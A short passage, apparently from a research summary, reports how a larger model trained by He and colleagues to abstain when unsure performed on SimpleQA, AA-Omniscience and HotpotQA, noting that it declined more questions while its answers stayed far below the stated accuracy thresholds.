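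The larger of He and colleagues' models did little better on SimpleQA, getting 8.3% right when told to answer everything. Its average shortfall against the stated thresholds implies that only about 9% of its answers were right when it was free to abstain. It declined far more questions than a model with ordinary training, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. On AA-Omniscience, its accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 after ordinary training. On HotpotQA, which was part of its training, the average shortfall was only one point. He and colleagues suggest that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, which leaves the model fewer questions it can answer reliably.
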